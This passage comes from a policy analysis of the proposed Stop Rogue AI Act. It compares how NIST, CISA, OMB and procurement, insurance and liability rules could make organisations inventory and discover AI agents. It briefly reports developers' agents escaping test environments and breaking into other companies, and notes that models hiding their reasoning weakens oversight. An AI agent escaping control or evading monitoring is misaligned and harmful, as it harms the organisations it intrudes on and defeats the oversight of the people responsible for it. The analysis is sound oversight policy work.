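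In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also told agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and to test and monitor any that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. A companion memorandum on buying AI exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. The exemption reduces paperwork, but it leaves out one of the main ways AI agents enter networks unnoticed.

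CISA can give civilian agencies binding orders. In February it ordered them to list all their edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, and to replace within 12 to 18 months those that no longer receive security updates, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). A June directive on fixing software flaws does not apply to contractors. CISA instead told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate agency systems, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

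CISA could probably use the same power to order agencies to list their AI agents, without waiting for Congress. It would first need a definition of an agent and a reliable way to look for one.

| Existing rule | Whom it binds | What the Stop Rogue AI Act would add |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance on agents | Nobody by itself | A one-year deadline and a list of subjects, including agent discovery |
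| NIST's catalogue of controls | Federal agencies | Pressure to finish the advice on agents |
| OMB memoranda on AI | Federal agencies | Purchasing duties in a law, which OMB could not withdraw |
| CISA directives | Civilian agencies | A standard to refer to, and a way to reach contractors |

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The Federal Acquisition Regulation is the most direct route, because a company that wants a federal contract has to accept its terms, but changing it is slow. President Biden ordered new cybersecurity terms for contractors in May 2021. Officials published two proposed rules in October 2023, and neither was final two years later.

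Regulators can give a voluntary standard some force without making it compulsory. A 2021 law requires US health officials, when deciding how heavily to penalise a hospital for a data breach, to consider whether it had followed recognised security practices, including NIST's, for the previous 12 months. If NIST published a standard for agents, hospitals would have a reason to follow it even if they sold nothing to the government.

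Insurers ask about security before they sell a policy, and a customer that answers falsely can lose its coverage. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could also ask whether a hospital keeps an inventory of its AI agents, but it would need a standard to judge whether the inventory is good.

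In court, a standard can help show what a careful company would have done. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied them at the time. Under that ruling, a company cannot excuse itself just by showing that its competitors are equally careless. A published NIST standard would make it easier for a victim of a rogue agent to argue that a company was careless, even if its competitors were too. A standard can also protect companies that follow it. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data-breach claims if they follow a recognised framework such as NIST's.

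Customers can copy a standard into their contracts, which would help the hospital most with its 200 suppliers. A supplier can easily refuse one hospital's request to revoke credentials within five minutes. If thousands of customers ask for the same limit because NIST recommends it, suppliers may find it cheaper to build it into the product.

Executive orders, state laws and federal purchasing requirements took up NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework within 18 months of its release in January 2023. National Law Review predicted in February that NIST's 2026 work on agents would also spread quickly, appearing in lawsuits and suppliers' questionnaires by 2027. That looks optimistic for agent discovery, since NIST has not yet written its advice on the subject. FedScoop also reports that a House task force on AI concluded that the 2023 framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and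 is not a standards document. A contract could therefore mention such a framework without requiring anything that a buyer could check.

### Four earlier attempts

The closest precedent is the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act, which became law in December 2020. It covers devices such as connected cameras and building sensors, which, like AI agents, can get onto a network without security staff noticing. Congress told NIST to write standards and, starting in December 2022, barred agencies from buying or using devices that would prevent them from meeting those standards. Agencies could get waivers in some cases.

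NIST did its part, but OMB had not set up the waiver process when the ban was about to take effect, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. OMB did not tell agencies to inventory these devices until December 2023, three years after the law passed and at least a year after the ban took effect. The inventories were due by the end of September 2024, and the GAO reported that December that most of the 23 large civilian agencies it reviewed had missed the deadline.

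CISA's 2022 directive on network assets, BOD 23-01, was much more precise. It gave agencies six months, until 3 April 2023, to start scanning automatically for everything on their networks every seven days and checking what they found for security flaws every 14 days. Agencies had to send the results of the flaw checks to a shared dashboard within 72 hours, so CISA could look at the data instead of relying on agencies' assurances. CISA already had a programme that supplied agencies with scanning tools.

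Tools alone do not guarantee a good list. The GAO examined that programme at three agencies in 2020, two years before the directive, and found that none fully met its requirements for managing hardware. This was partly because contractors had not always given each device a unique identifier, so agencies could not reliably match devices to their systems. An inventory of agents would have the same problem whenever several agents share an account. Network scans look for devices with an address, so they would also miss an agent on a supplier's computers.

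A presidential order in December 2020 required agencies to list their AI uses. Three years later, the GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five had given complete information about each use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their lists. Congress had meanwhile written the requirement into law, and OMB gave agencies more detailed instructions. In 2025, the GAO counted 1,110 uses in the 2024 lists of 11 agencies, up from 571 in their 2023 lists. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but agencies were also using more AI. Their reported uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

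These lists show that agencies can improve at a repeated task, but they are much easier to make than an inventory of agents. Someone in the agency normally knows about an official AI project, and a list of uses would need only one entry for "reads referral letters", whether one agent or 300 did the work.

The attempt to check software makers was the least successful. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to collect a signed form from each supplier affirming that it followed NIST's advice on secure development. CISA didn't finish the form until March 2024, and agencies had up to six months after that to collect it for most of their software. A company could sign without supplying evidence. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to require evidence and have CISA check it, but President Trump cancelled those instructions in June. OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026, calling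 it unproven and burdensome, and let each agency decide what to ask suppliers for.

OMB's complaint has some merit, because a buyer learns little from a signed form unless someone checks it. But OMB withdrew the requirement less than two years after the form was ready, and the checks that might have made the form useful never began. The Stop Rogue AI Act's purchasing duty would be harder to reverse because it would be written into law.

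BOD 23-01 is the best model of the four for the bill. If CISA required agencies to search for AI agents every week and report the results, CISA could compare them with each agency's list of approved agents. It could also plant harmless agents to test whether an agency's search finds them. An annual statement that an agency has an inventory would take less work, but the inventory might list only agents that nobody was worried about.

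### What could go wrong with a mandate

Organisations may keep following a standard after the reasons for it no longer hold. In 2003 NIST advised people to use passwords with a mix of characters and to change them regularly. Many people made only small, predictable changes, such as replacing "1" with "2". NIST dropped the advice on regular changes in 2017, but many employers kept the rule for years because it was in their policies and contracts. A standard for agents could become outdated faster. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which would already have weakened a standard that relied on reading a model's written reasoning. If contracts required only results, NIST could put methods in separate guidance and revise it without changing the contracts.

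Companies can also claim to comply when they don't. In 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP told the Defense Department that it scored 104 for meeting NIST security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later scored it at −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle claims that it had misled the government about its security. Penalties like this give contractors a reason to be honest, but they come years later and only if someone discovers the false statement.

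Independent checks are expensive for small contractors. The Defense Department estimated in 2024 that a small company would spend about $105,000 every three years on an outside assessment and related paperwork for the department's main contractor security standard. That is about $35,000 a year, or 3.5% of sales for a company with $1 million in federal work. A larger company would spend about $39,000 a year, or 0.04% of $100 million in sales. These figures exclude the cost of the security measures themselves. NIST and the agencies could reduce the burden by requiring outside checks only for agents that can reach sensitive data or spend money, and by letting contractors use an approved product without having it assessed again.

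Existing contracts, which the June amendment would have exempted, are a simpler problem. Many federal contracts run for one year, with options to extend for up to four more. If the new terms applied whenever an agency used an option, nearly all of these contracts would include them within a year. Congress would have precedents in the 2020 law on connected devices and OMB's memorandum on buying AI, which both cover renewals.

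Tight deadlines can cause damage. Greig and Smalley report that in November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked outages at banks, technology companies and airlines to the rush to repair software flaws that AI tools had found. The June directive from CISA (2026) tries to limit such disruption by requiring agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and letting them defer the rest. A standard for agents could do the same. An unknown agent that can delete records needs attention within minutes, but one that only reads public web pages could wait until next week.

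### Whether NIST and CISA have the people

NIST has useful work on identity and access tokens to build on, but its slow progress on the agent overlays suggests it would struggle to meet the bill's one-year deadline. The team may also be small. The February concept paper and the October tenets each had four authors, including Harold Booth, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, and Fisher and Galluzzo also wrote the August blog post.

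In 2024, NIST had more work than it could handle and fell so far behind in analysing newly reported software flaws that thousands of entries in its public database lacked details that security teams use to decide what to repair. If NIST had to choose between maintaining that database and developing a new standard for agents, one of them would probably suffer.

CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year. Helping dozens of agencies carry out a directive takes many more people than writing one, and BOD 23-01 depended on CISA's shared tools and dashboard. Senators Cantwell and Rounds also want CISA to speed up the use of AI defences across banks, hospitals, utilities and government. Without more staff, CISA would have to choose between that and checking whether agencies' inventories of agents are accurate.

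Congress could authorize funding for both agencies in the bill, but it would still have to appropriate the money in a spending law. A budget of $20 million a year would pay for about 80 people at $250,000 each, including overhead. That is much less than it would cost federal agencies to buy monitoring tools that follow a poor standard.

### Voluntary standards or binding duties

The Trump administration prefers voluntary standards. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Sabin reported that US officials made a similar case to the G20 in September. The government's advice to developers after the summer's break-ins was also voluntary. Supporters can point out that NIST can revise guidance much faster than officials can change a regulation. The companies that build agents also know the most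 about them, and they may be more willing to share what went wrong if nobody will use it to fine them.

The Biden administration came to doubt that voluntary cybersecurity measures were enough. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 said these measures had improved the protection of critical infrastructure, but that without mandatory requirements the results had been inadequate and inconsistent. Evidence about agents also suggests that voluntary measures fall short. National Law Review cites a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, in which only 14.4% of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. The developers whose agents escaped this summer had money and expert staff, yet security experts told CyberScoop that the developers' test environments lacked basic technical controls and outside monitoring.

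A commenter from Atsign, an identity software company, made a more practical objection under NIST's August blog post. People give agents their own passwords because it is the fastest way to get an agent working, the commenter argued, and guidance will not change that unless the safe way is also the easiest. NIST agrees, at least about consumers. This is a good argument for putting the duty on suppliers, who can change the default settings for thousands of customers at once.

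Voluntary standards suit an organisation protecting its own operations better than a developer whose agents could harm strangers. A hospital loses bookings if its scheduling agent stops working, so it has its own reasons to follow good advice. But if a developer's agent breaks into another company, most of the immediate damage falls on that company, and the developer may never pay for it. The Stop Rogue AI Act would leave both the hospital and the developer free to ignore the standards unless they sell to the government.

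Binding duties can also backfire. If an organisation had to report every unauthorised agent it found and could face a penalty for each, its managers would have a reason not to search thoroughly. A better rule would penalise failing to search and protect an organisation that finds an agent and deals with it promptly.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must monitor the systems, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. For most companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical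 devices. An agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency would count as high-risk, but one that only books routine appointments probably would not, even if it could read every referral letter. The duties cover only systems that an organisation has chosen to use, so they would do little to help a European hospital find an agent it had never approved.
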